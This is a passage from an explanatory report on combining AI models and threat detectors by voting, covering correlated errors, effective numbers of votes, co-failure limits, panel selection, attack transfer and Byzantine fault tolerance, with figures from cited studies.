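The worst program accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures, and the other 47 average about 173 each, so much of the fall from 387 comes from outvoting one bad program. Voting did much less about the shared mistake. The 5,452 triples that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, and the maximum was 419, which is also the number of inputs with joint failures within each of the three languages. Voting seems to have corrected the circle mistake when only one program in a triple had it, but to have prevented almost none of the failures when two did.

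The experiment covers one specification, with one program for each combination of model, tool and language. A second run would probably give different counts. Ron and colleagues also list overlapping training data as a confounder.

### Language models choose the same wrong answers

Coding agents are a special case because the programs they write do the voting, while in most multi-model systems the models answer each case themselves. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

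Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Buyers who choose better models from several suppliers may therefore get less diversity than they expect.

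Random choice is a somewhat low baseline, since wrong options are rarely equally plausible. When both are wrong, two models with nothing in common would still agree more than a third of the time if one wrong option looked much more plausible than the others. But shared wrong answers harm a vote just as much whatever their cause.

With yes-or-no labels, wrong detectors always agree, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong on the same event. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and error correlation ρ:

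P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ is 0 when the models' errors are unrelated and, if the models have equal error rates, 1 when their errors always coincide. The formula shows that a low correlation helps little if the second model is inaccurate. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from the internal activations of pairs of models. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, this share rose slightly.

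### Nine judges, about two votes

Even a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 removes most of the benefit of a large panel. The *effective number of votes* measures this loss. It is the number of independent votes that would carry the same information as the panel's correlated votes.

Suppose n votes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives

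effective votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

If r = 0, the panel has its full n votes, and if r = 1, it has one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had each labelled, and counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of those people. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of votes was

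9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 ≈ 2.18.

More judges would barely help. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/r, or about 2.6 votes, and the first five judges already supply 1.96.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the same judges erred independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independence predicts less than one.

All nine judges, from seven model families, gave the same answer on 319 items. That answer was right on 90.9% of them and wrong on the other 29. A system that sends only disagreements to a human operator would accept all 29 wrong answers without review.

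The figure of 2.18 describes how much averaging reduces random variation, and one cannot convert it directly into the accuracy of a majority vote. Some of the shared "errors" behind it may also be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. However, differences in difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only about 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%. This is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's account, because the items that are hard for language models need not be the ones that divide people. The effective number also stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on two further sets of language questions and on a task of choosing the better of two responses.

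### The co-failure ceiling

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) uses β for the *co-failure rate*, the share of cases on which every model in the pool is wrong. Chen proves that a policy that always returns one of the models' answers can be right at most 1 − β of the time, because when every model is wrong, any answer it could return is wrong too. This limit applies to majority votes, weighted votes and routers, which choose one model for each question. It doesn't apply to a system that composes a new answer or asks a person.

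Such a policy can therefore beat the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus β. Chen measured both quantities for up to 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17, so β was 5.2%. The best model scored 83.6%, and a perfect router could have reached 94.8%.

The format of the task made a large difference to how often all the models failed together. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions and asked for free answers, every model failed on ten, or 12.7%. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model usually guesses correctly, which lowers β without helping a voting system identify the right answer. A threat detector also chooses from a short list, with only two possible labels, but a lucky correct guess is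 less likely if its cutoff is strict and the event resembles harmless traffic.

Majority votes usually score well below the ceiling, which is the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly, because the majority can be wrong when some models are right. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). All 15 failed on only five questions, so the ceiling was 98.4%, but the majority vote scored 84.3%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

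Chen also proves that when there are three or more models, the correlations between pairs of them are not enough to calculate β. The running example, in which three detectors each miss 100 of 1,000 threats, can show why. The table gives three ways the misses could be distributed.

| Pattern of misses | Missed by all three | Missed by exactly two | Missed by exactly one | Missed by none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
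| Independent | 1 | 27 | 243 | 729 |
| Overlaps only in threes | 10 | 0 | 270 | 720 |
| Overlaps only in pairs | 0 | 30 | 240 | 730 |

In every row, each detector misses 100 threats and each pair of detectors shares 10 misses. Independence predicts the same overlap, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. But the any-vote rule misses 1 threat in the first row, 10 in the second and none in the third, a difference that can't be detected by comparing only pairs.

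On real models, estimates based on pairwise correlations tend to understate how often all the models fail together, which makes a system look safer than it is. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the pairwise correlations on the mathematics problems, and it predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of them, less than half the observed 5.2%. The prediction was accurate for two models and got worse as the pool grew. Chen attributes the gap to a *common mode*, a small set of problems on which every model fails. Because there were only 17 such problems, the size of the gap is uncertain, and the 95% interval for the observed rate, β, runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

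The remedy is to count joint failures directly on labelled cases. This requires no new model or router, but measuring rare failures takes many cases. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 threats get past every detector, a company needs to test about 3,000 labelled threats and find no joint misses.

### The running example with a shared blind spot

To add a common mode to the running example, suppose that all three detectors miss the same 40 of the 1,000 threats (4%), perhaps because their training data all lacked that kind of attack, and that they err independently on the other 960. Each detector still misses 100 threats in total, so it misses 60 of those 960, or 6.25%.

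Under the any-vote rule, the system misses the 40 invisible threats plus 960 × 0.0625³, which is about 0.2. The other rules work the same way:

| Rule for raising the alarm | Threats missed if detectors are independent | Threats missed with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 100 | 100 |
| Any vote (1-of-3) | 1 | 40 |
| Majority (2-of-3) | 28 | 51 |
| Unanimity (3-of-3) | 271 | 209 |

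The same change hurts one rule and helps another because it affects how the misses are spread over the threats. The three detectors make 300 misses between them in both columns. In the independent case, these fall on 271 different threats, mostly one miss each. With the blind spot, 120 of the 300 misses fall on the same 40 threats, and only 209 threats are missed by at least one detector.

The any-vote rule misses a threat only when all three models miss it, so overlapping misses harm this rule most. If the alarm requires all three votes, one miss is enough to lose the threat, and further misses on the same threat make no difference. Overlap therefore helps the unanimous rule by concentrating the misses on fewer threats, but the rule still misses far more threats than the other two.

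Adding detectors would not help if they all had the same blind spot. With thirty detectors instead of three, the any-vote rule would still miss 40 threats and would raise more false alarms.

The blind spot also changes which rule is best. If false alarms remain independent, moving from the majority rule to the any-vote rule catches about 11 more threats instead of 27, for the same 135,000 extra false alarms. The any-vote rule is worthwhile only if a miss is at least as bad as about 12,800 false alarms, up from 5,009. The majority rule beats unanimity only if a miss is at least as bad as 45 false alarms, up from 29. A designer who set the threshold with the independence formulas might accept extra false alarms in return for fewer additional detections than expected.

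False alarms can also share causes, with the opposite effect. Suppose that 2% of harmless events trigger all three detectors for a shared reason, while each detector's overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%. The unanimity rule then produces about 20,000 false alarms instead of 125, and the majority rule about 22,700 instead of 7,240. The any-vote rule produces fewer, about 107,000 instead of 142,500.

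The 4% figure is an assumption, but it produces a realistic correlation. Two detectors both miss a threat with probability 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625² = 0.04375. By the formula for two models, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.375, close to the 0.391 that Kohli measured. At that correlation, the three detectors are worth about 1.7 effective votes. Kohli's models judged sentences, though, and real threat detectors could share more or fewer of their misses. An attacker who sends all the detectors the same misleading message could also cause a shared failure that no earlier test had shown.

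### Better than the average member, worse than the best

Whether a panel looks worthwhile depends heavily on the comparison. Chen tested every group of three from 15 models and found that a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard set of questions, and 2 points less accurate on an easier set. Ron and colleagues instead compared groups of three programs with the average program, and called their result the strongest evidence yet for N-version programming with coding agents.

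Several studies contain enough data for both comparisons. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Solutions that passed a basic screening were fully correct 88% of the time on average. Majority voting raised this to 90% with three solutions and 91% with five, less than half the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. The best single model reached 98%, and no combination beat it.

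| Study | Errors of the average member | Errors of the vote | Errors of the best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs, nine models | 32.5% | 28.0% | 28.2% |
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law, 15 models | 25.4% | 15.7% | 9.5% |
| Nogueira and colleagues, programming problems, five solutions | 12% | 9% | 2% |
| Ron and colleagues, missile program, three versions | 387 per million | 131 per million | 0 |

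The vote makes fewer errors than the average model in every row, but it never clearly beats the best one. On Colombian law, it makes 38% fewer errors than the average model and 65% more than the best. Kohli uses this difference between baselines to explain a conflict with an earlier paper. Verga and colleagues found in 2024 that panels outperform individual judges, but they compared the panels with the average judge.

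The gap between the two baselines measures how unequal the members are. If all members are equally good, the best member is no better than the average, and correlated errors are the only obstacle to the vote beating both. The detectors in the running example are equally good, so voting looks favourable there even with the blind spot. The majority rule misses 51 threats, while each detector alone misses 100. Correlated errors limit what a vote can gain, but a vote that does far worse than its best member usually also gives too much weight to many weak members. Chen found that with models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the single best model by about 2.7 percentage points.

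The best member is the right comparison for someone who can identify it beforehand. Most of these studies identify it afterwards, from the same questions they use to score it, which somewhat inflates its score. The best member may also change with the task. In Kohli's tests, a Qwen model was the best judge on one set of sentence pairs and a Claude model on another. When components are very reliable, identifying the best one can be nearly impossible. A program that fails on 419 of a million inputs passes a 200-test screening 92% of the time, so the screening in the coding-agent experiment was unlikely to separate the flawless programs from those with the circle mistake. The average is the fair baseline for someone who has to pick one of those 48 programs blindly.

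A company with thousands of labelled examples of the attacks it expects should probably start with its best detector, and add others only if the combination beats that detector on new data. If it has few examples, or expects the attacks to change, it has less reason to trust its ranking of detectors. Neither baseline accounts for the best model degrading or no longer responding after the company has chosen it. All the figures in the table come from panels whose members were working normally, so they leave out protection against such failures, which is much of the reason for having redundancy.

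## How can models be combined so that they fail on different cases?

Differences between models help only if they affect which cases the models get wrong. A model with a different architecture, a sensor that measures something else, or a fixed rule can catch errors that a second similar model would repeat. Accuracy still matters, because adding weak models for variety can produce a worse panel than ignoring diversity.

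### Sources of diversity

The easiest step is to use models from different developers. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) tested 12 language models on true-or-false medical questions. Errors correlated at about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. These figures measure correlation in the models' underlying tendency to err, and are usually higher than plain error correlations such as Kohli's. The advantage of mixing families depends on the task. On general-knowledge questions, the correlation between families was 0.6 to 0.7. On film reviews, where every model was more than 90% accurate, the average correlation across all pairs was 0.90.

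Training models on different random samples of the same data does not make them different enough to remove shared blind spots. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into halves and trained a copy of the same network on each. The summed outputs were correct 99.57% of the time, compared with 99.58% for one network trained on all the images, so combining the networks only made up for the smaller training sets. If a company's data contain no examples of some kind of attack, neither will any random half of them, so a new detector needs data from elsewhere to cover that attack.

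Changing the architecture reduces shared errors more. Two of Doran and Reif's fully connected networks, which link every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, gave the same wrong answer on 112 of 10,000 test digits. When a convolutional network, which detects small local patterns, replaced one of them, the number fell to 19. Part of the drop occurred because the convolutional network was more accurate, with only 42 errors in total. Still, 19 is well above the overlap of less than one digit expected if the errors had been independent.

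*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compares several kinds of diversity on images from a driving simulator. It measures *coverage*, the share of detections on which at least one detector is right (one minus the co-failure rate).

| System | Coverage |
|---|---|
| One YOLOv8n detector, one camera | 80.6% |
| Same detector, second camera 30 cm to the side | 84.5% |
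| Same camera, plus YOLOv5n (same family) | 84.5% |
| Same camera, plus SSD (different architecture) | 84.7% |
| Same camera, plus RT-DETR (different architecture) | 90.4% |
| Same camera, plus FCOS (different architecture) | 92.2% |
| Same detector, five cameras | 90.3% |

Adding a second camera right beside the first increased coverage about as much as adding a second YOLO model, and it took five cameras to match one well-chosen new architecture. But SSD, which also has a different architecture, added hardly more to a YOLO model than another YOLO did. When paired with FCOS, however, SSD reached 92.9%, the highest coverage of any pair. A model can therefore be called "diverse" only relative to the particular models it is combined with.

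Coverage is only an upper limit on what a vote can achieve. A vote among four of these architectures scored 0.609 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 0.588 for the best single detector.

Light or weather that blinds one camera can also blind the camera beside it, but may not affect a sensor that works on a different principle. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, suggest using cameras for some modules in a self-driving car and radar for others, so that a blinded camera does not disable every module. They don't measure the benefit, but the reasoning is sound because no model can recover information that its sensor never recorded.

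Even presenting the same information in another form can change which cases a model gets wrong. Doran and Reif took the eleven images of the digit 8 that their network misread and rotated them in steps of one degree. The network read each one correctly at some angles. In practice, a system couldn't tell which angle gave the correct answer, but it could mark the case as uncertain if a slight rotation changed the answer.

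Designers can also train the models on different tasks. One model might learn to sort all messages into harmless ones and several kinds of threat, while another learns only to tell the kinds of threat apart. The two then learn different boundaries from the same examples.

Finally, one component can be a hand-written rule instead of a trained model. For example, a rule based on how fast people can travel might flag an account that logs in from Tokyo an hour after logging in from London. Such a rule fails on cases its designer didn't foresee, but these failures don't come from the training data that the models share.

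### Why a weak but different check can help

In the running example with the shared blind spot, all three detectors miss the same 40 threats, and the majority rule misses 51 in total.

Suppose the company adds a fixed rule that catches half of the threats the models detect and half of those they miss, and flags 0.1% of harmless events. Used alone, the rule would miss 500 threats. If it can raise an alarm by itself alongside the models, the system misses about 25 threats instead of 51, and false alarms rise only from about 7,240 to 8,230.

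The rule needs that authority to be useful here. If it were just a fourth vote and the alarm still needed two votes, the system would miss all 40 invisible threats as before, because only the rule would flag any of them.

One of deVadoss and Artzt's examples has this problem. Four of a car's five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, one classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. This is the right outcome if the fifth module is wrong. But if that module has the only sensor that can distinguish a bag from a person, the vote discards the sensor's information. Equal votes suit components that receive roughly the same information, but a component with unique information may need a veto, at least if it rarely gives false alarms.

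### Choosing a panel with labelled examples

A company with a dozen candidate models may be able to afford only five per event. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors are independent, the five most accurate models are the best choice. For correlated models they propose a method based on *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The method works as follows:

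1. Run every candidate on a set of labelled examples and record its answers.
2. Choose the model whose answers carry the most information about the correct label. This is normally the most accurate model.
3. For each remaining model, estimate how much its answer would add to what the chosen models already reveal, and choose the one that adds most.
4. Repeat step 3 until the budget runs out.

The method is *greedy*, meaning that it takes the best next step without checking every possible panel. If errors are equally likely whichever label is correct, the information that a new model adds is

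I(label; new answer) − I(new answer; chosen answers) + I(new errors; chosen errors).

The first term rewards accuracy, the second penalises repetition, and the third rewards a relationship between the models' errors. Such a relationship can be useful. For instance, if two models never err on the same case, they must be right whenever they agree.

To combine the answers, the system looks up each pattern of votes in the labelled examples and returns the label that was more often correct for that pattern. On the medical questions, five greedily chosen models had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The greedy panel contained two OpenAI models and one each from Qwen, Moonshot and Google. A rival method that used only the first two terms levelled off at an error rate of around 17.3%, because it chose weak models early to avoid repetition.

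These gains are small. The best single model had an error rate of about 16.9%. The five most accurate models together did no better, and the greedy panel beat the best single model by just over half a percentage point.

Larger panels did not help either. On the general-knowledge questions, the error rate rose from 14.1% with six models to about 17% with all 13. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns, and there were only 8,000 labelled examples to learn them from. A company with a few hundred known attacks would run into this problem with far fewer models.

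Even with unlimited examples, correlation sets a floor. If every model has accuracy α and every pair has the same underlying correlation ρ, the error rate of an infinitely large panel is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are 80% accurate with a correlation of 0.55, the average on the medical questions, this comes to about 13%. Lowering the correlation to 0.4 would reduce the floor to about 9%, which no number of extra models could do.

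### Choosing a panel without labelled examples

Labelled attacks are often scarce, so a method that needs none would be valuable. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate how differently two language models produce text, and use this to predict whether they will make the same mistakes. Their method relies on file compression:

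1. Give all the models the same open-ended prompts and collect their responses.
2. For two models, compress a response from each separately, then compress the two joined together. If the joined text takes up little more space than one response alone, the responses share a lot of structure.
3. Shuffle the bytes of each response and repeat the measurement. Shuffling preserves the length and the mix of characters but destroys the order.
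4. Subtract the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts predict. The remainder is a score for differences in how the models order and structure their text.
5. Choose the panel with the highest effective number of distinct members according to these scores.

Tieman and Markou applied this score to 38 models and 100 prompts, then tested the models on ten unrelated sets of questions. Pairs of models with higher scores tended to share fewer wrong answers, but the correlation was modest, averaging −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Once they held the score fixed, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors.

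They then compared the 200 highest-scoring panels of five with other panels of similar accuracy. A panel answered a question only if at least three members agreed on the answer.

| Per 100 questions | Panels chosen for diversity | Panels of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Unanswered | about 16.2 | about 15.7 |

Choosing for diversity thus removed about one wrong answer in ten. Roughly two thirds of the reduction became correct answers, and the rest became unanswered questions, which a system could pass to a person. When four of five members had to agree, the diverse panels answered fewer questions but were no more accurate on the ones they answered. Diversity helps under a majority rule because the other members can outvote an error, whereas under a stricter rule much of the same disagreement only leaves more questions unanswered.

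The method needs text to compress, so it can't be applied directly to detectors that return only a label or a score. It also can only find diversity that already exists among the models, and Tieman and Markou found little among models from 20 providers.

### A content filter with nine voters

GermEval 2026 was a competition to detect harmful content in German tweets from a right-wing extremist network. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the system that won all four tasks with panels of nine language models. Harmful tweets were rare in every task, much as threats are in threat detection.

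Each panel had nine voters with equal votes, in three groups of three. Voters within a group shared a base model, a training method and a task framing, and differed only in which four fifths of the data they were trained on. The groups differed in at least the base model or the training method. Some models were trained to write out the label, while others had an extra layer that chose it directly. Some were trained on all four tasks, some on only one, and some on only the harmful tweets for one task, to tell the kinds of harm apart.

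The specialists in kinds of harm could never answer "harmless", which seems risky because at least 87% of tweets are harmless. But they held only three votes, so they could not overturn a decision when at least five of the other six voters agreed. When fewer than five agreed, the specialists changed 71% of decisions in the task on hostility to the democratic order, mostly from harmless to harmful. This arrangement helps with doubtful cases, but it can't correct a mistake that all six other voters make.

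Including specialists did not always help. On the democratic-order task, a specialist built on a model with 128 billion parameters helped raise the score to 71.6 out of 100. The score averages performance over all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. A similar panel with an 8-billion-parameter specialist scored 64.4, below the 66.9 of a simpler panel with no specialist. On the violence task, panels with specialists did best in internal tests but worse than the winning panel on the hidden test.

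Steigerwald and colleagues credit their competition result to the independence of the voters' errors, but they did not measure that independence on the test, where the correct labels were secret. They measured agreement between voters instead, and it was lowest on the democratic-order task. The panel's design partly explains this, because voters that cannot output "harmless" must disagree with voters that usually do. All six of the team's entries were panels, so the competition result doesn't show how much voting improved on the best single model.

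### Majority, weighted and soft voting in image recognition

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) tested different ways to combine the image networks AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. On about 6,300 images of German traffic signs, the networks alone were 94.3%, 97.3% and 98.2% accurate.

Their weighted voting gives more weight to networks that make fewer dangerous mistakes. *Soft voting* adds up the probabilities that the networks assign to each sign, so a network counts for more when it is more confident. Weighted soft voting combines the two methods. Gao and colleagues also counted severe errors, such as reading a limit of 30 km/h as 80, and repeated the test on images that an attack had subtly altered.

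| Method | Correct, normal images | Severe errors | Correct, strongest attack | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97.9% | 16 | 61.7% | 324 |
| Weighted | 98.2% | 16 | 60.9% | 64 |
| Soft | 98.3% | 15 | 61.9% | 70 |
| Weighted soft | 98.4% | 14 | 62.2% | 48 |

On normal images, the majority vote did slightly worse than EfficientNetB0 alone. The weighted vote gave exactly the same results as EfficientNetB0 because that network's weight was 0.573, more than the other two combined. It therefore decided every vote, and the other two networks provided no effective redundancy. Soft voting avoids this problem because the other two can still outweigh EfficientNetB0 when it is unsure, but soft voting beat EfficientNetB0 alone by only about a dozen images.

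Under attack, all four methods were about equally accurate, but majority voting made several times as many severe errors. A likely cause is its fallback. When all three networks disagreed, it used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest of the three. Designers who choose majority voting therefore also need to choose carefully what happens when there is no majority.

### Attacks that work on several models

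Even without an attacker, models' errors overlap because some cases are hard. An attacker can increase the overlap by looking for inputs that fool every model at once. This is possible because an input designed to fool one model often fools others, including models the attacker has never accessed. This effect, called *transfer*, means that a weakness in one detector can become a common-cause failure.

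Suppose that altered attacks get past each of three detectors 41% of the time. Under the any-vote rule, about 7% would get past the whole system if the detectors failed independently. If the same alterations fooled all three, 41% would get past, the same as with one detector.

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) compares fifteen models that detect network intrusions. Alatawi created altered attacks against one substitute model and tested them on the others. An ensemble that had also trained on examples of altered attacks cut the average evasion rate from 41% to 3%. Earlier studies that Alatawi reviews report conflicting results on whether an ensemble without such training resists attacks better than a single model. The 3% applies only to attacks prepared against the substitute, and an attacker who could study the ensemble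 itself might do better.

Diverse panels can also protect language models that judge other models' answers from attack. In Maloyan's *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), attacks succeeded against one small model up to 73.8% of the time, and up to 62.6% of attacks transferred between open models. A committee of seven models from different families reduced the success rate to 19.3%. The 73.8% figure is for the most vulnerable model, so a company that already used a more robust one would gain less.

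### When a majority vote is provably robust

Tests cover only the attacks that someone tried, while a proof has to cover every change an attacker is allowed to make. For a majority vote, the proof must show that more than half of all the votes would stay the same under every such change. The remaining models can then do anything without affecting the result.

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) applies this idea to weighted votes. Some models come with a *certificate*, a proof that their answer to a given input won't change if the input changes slightly. The vote is certified if the winning answer would still win after every model without a certificate switched to the runner-up. Suppose five equally weighted models vote 4 to 1 to raise the alarm. If three of the four have certificates, the worst case is 3 to 2 for the alarm, so the vote is certified. If only two do, the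 alarm could lose 2 to 3, so the vote isn't certified.

Another way to get a guarantee is to give every model different inputs. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divide the features, such as readings from different sensors, so that no two models share any. An attacker who controls one feature can then change at most one vote. Each changed vote narrows the gap between the top two answers by at most two, so the result is safe as long as the number of corrupted features is less than half the gap. For example, if 11 models vote 9 to 2, an attacker can corrupt any three features and the majority still holds by at least 6 to 5.

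The guarantee also covers features that the attacker corrupted in the training data. In tests on weather data, it protected the median prediction against four corrupted features, compared with one for the best earlier method. The drawback is that each model uses only part of the evidence, although Hammoudeh and Lowd report little or no loss of accuracy. The guarantee does not hold against an attacker who can rewrite the whole input, as the sender of a fraudulent email can.

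### Byzantine fault tolerance

A compromised component can send conflicting answers to the others, reporting to one that an event is a threat and to another that it is harmless. Computer scientists call arbitrary misbehaviour of this kind a *Byzantine fault*, and a system that still works correctly with up to f such components is *Byzantine fault-tolerant*. The number of components the system needs depends on which part of it counts the votes.

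If a trusted voter receives every answer directly, 2f + 1 components are enough to tolerate f faulty ones, provided that all the working components give the same correct answer. At least f + 1 votes are then correct, which is a majority. For one fault, three components are enough, as in triple modular redundancy.

Without a trusted voter, the components have to reach agreement by sending each other messages. In the classic setting, where messages are unsigned, tolerating f faulty components requires at least 3f + 1 components in total, so tolerating one requires four. With only three components, A, B and C, B might send A a vote to raise the alarm while C reports to A that B voted to clear the event. A can't determine whether B sent two different votes or C misreported B's vote. Signatures would expose such a false report, and with reliable message timing they can reduce the number of components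 needed.

deVadoss and Artzt propose this approach for AI systems. In the standard protocol, a decision needs the support of 2f + 1 of the 3f + 1 components. Any two groups of that size share at least f + 1 members, so at least one working component belongs to both. That component will not support two conflicting decisions, which means that the system can't reach both. With four components, for example, three must agree.

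These guarantees hold only if at most f components are faulty. In an AI system, a component counts as faulty whenever its label is wrong, so it can be faulty on one event and not on the next. Three detectors with a trusted voter can tolerate one wrong label, but all three mislabel each of the 40 threats in their shared blind spot, where a Byzantine protocol would only help them agree on the wrong label.

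The Space Shuttle had four redundant computers that ran in step and voted out any that disagreed, and a fifth, independent computer as a backup. Voting could not have caught a fault that all four shared, but the fifth computer might still have worked.

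## How have unanimity and majority rules performed in practice?

Requiring more agreement has reduced one kind of error and increased the other, as the formulas predict. Extra panel members have usually helped less than they would have if their errors were independent. Tests of AI panels seldom compare unanimity with a majority on the same cases. Breast-cancer screening has a longer record because many countries had two people read every mammogram long before AI could. These countries settled disagreements between readers in different ways.

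### Unanimous juries for database queries

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested juries of language models that decide whether to accept a model-written database query. They asked 15 open models to turn 82 plain-language requests about an online shop into SQL, the standard database query language. The six most accurate models served as judges, and their 492 queries were the test cases. A query counted as correct if it gave the same results as a human-written query on ten databases.

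Ullah and Serwadda tried every possible jury of one to six judges. A jury accepted a query only if all its members judged it correct. Requiring unanimity to accept a query is the same as using the any-vote rule to flag wrong ones.

Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best juries of two or three still accepted nearly all the correct queries, but less than about 60% of the wrong ones. Almost every jury of four or five accepted few wrong queries, but these juries also accepted fewer correct ones, because each extra judge could veto a query. The only jury of six continued the trend.

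Ullah and Serwadda ranked the juries by subtracting the share of wrong queries each accepted from the share of correct queries it accepted. A perfect jury would score 1, and one that guessed would score 0. The best single judge scored just under 0.4, and the best pairs and trios scored only slightly higher. If three judges each accepted 60% of the wrong queries and erred independently, all three would accept only 22% of them. The small improvement therefore suggests that most of the judges wrongly accepted the same queries. The estimates are rough because five of the six models answered almost every request correctly, which probably left few wrong queries to test the juries on.

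The choice of judges mattered as well as their number. Juries that included OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were often among the best of their size. Results also depended on which model wrote the query. The larger gpt-oss model scored above 0.8 when judging CodeLlama's queries, about twice its score on all 492 queries. CodeLlama scored about zero when judging its own. A company that gets most of its queries from one model should therefore test its jury on that model's output.

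Unanimity suits this task if a wrong query can silently corrupt an analysis, while a rejected query only takes a person some time to review. But Ullah and Serwadda did not test majority voting, so their results don't show how many more correct queries a majority would have accepted, or at what risk. They also argue for unanimity because judges can share errors, which a majority may amplify. This is only partly right, because a wrong query that every judge accepts passes under both rules. Shared errors also shrink the advantage of unanimity, just as the blind spot in the running example hurt the any-vote rule most.

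### Accuracy, trust and yield

A panel can also decline to answer when too few of its members agree. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, analysed panels in which the most common answer wins only if it has at least k votes. Otherwise, or if there is a tie, the panel abstains. They use three measures:

- *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the panel answers correctly.
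- *Trust* is the share of the panel's answers that are correct.
- *Yield* is the share of all questions that the panel answers at all.

Accuracy therefore equals trust times yield.

Raising the vote threshold k cannot increase accuracy, because it never changes which answer has the most votes. It can only turn answers into abstentions, and some of those answers may have been right. Trust rises if the lost answers were wrong more often than the ones that remain.

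Suppose a panel answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right, so its accuracy and trust are both 70%. With a stricter threshold, it abstains on 40 of them, including 15 it had answered correctly and 25 it had answered incorrectly. It now gives 55 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 55% and yield to 60%, but trust rises to 92%.

Whether voting works depends on how the model goes wrong. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues call a question *bewildering* if the model's guesses scatter over many wrong answers, and *deceptive* if they concentrate on one wrong answer. Scattered guesses rarely reach a high threshold, so the panel abstains. But if the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, that wrong answer tends to win, and a larger panel makes this more likely.

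The panel in the main experiment was 50 runs of one model, Llama 3 70B, which had to answer multiplication problems without showing its work. Trust rose from 0.61 to 0.88 as the threshold became stricter. On expressions with several operations, it rose from 0.48 to 0.65. Voting made the panel no more accurate than a single run in either case, but it did improve accuracy when the model could write out its reasoning.

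A smaller Llama 3 model then extracted three findings from 500 heart-ultrasound reports. Trust rose from 0.70 to 0.93 for the severity of a leaking mitral valve. It rose less, to 0.98, for the heart's pumping capacity, where a single run was already 94% accurate.

Llama 3 is now an old model, and asking one model repeatedly is a weak form of redundancy. Repetition reveals which questions the model answers inconsistently, but a mistake it makes consistently can pass a unanimous vote. A strict threshold has a similar effect on a panel of different models. Requiring unanimity from Kohli's nine judges would have raised trust from 72.0% to 90.9%, but lowered yield to 31.9% and accuracy to 29.0%.

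A strict threshold therefore suits users who can tolerate missing answers better than wrong ones, such as a hospital where staff can fill in the gaps by hand. If every question needs an automatic answer, the most permissive threshold is best.

### Two readers for every mammogram

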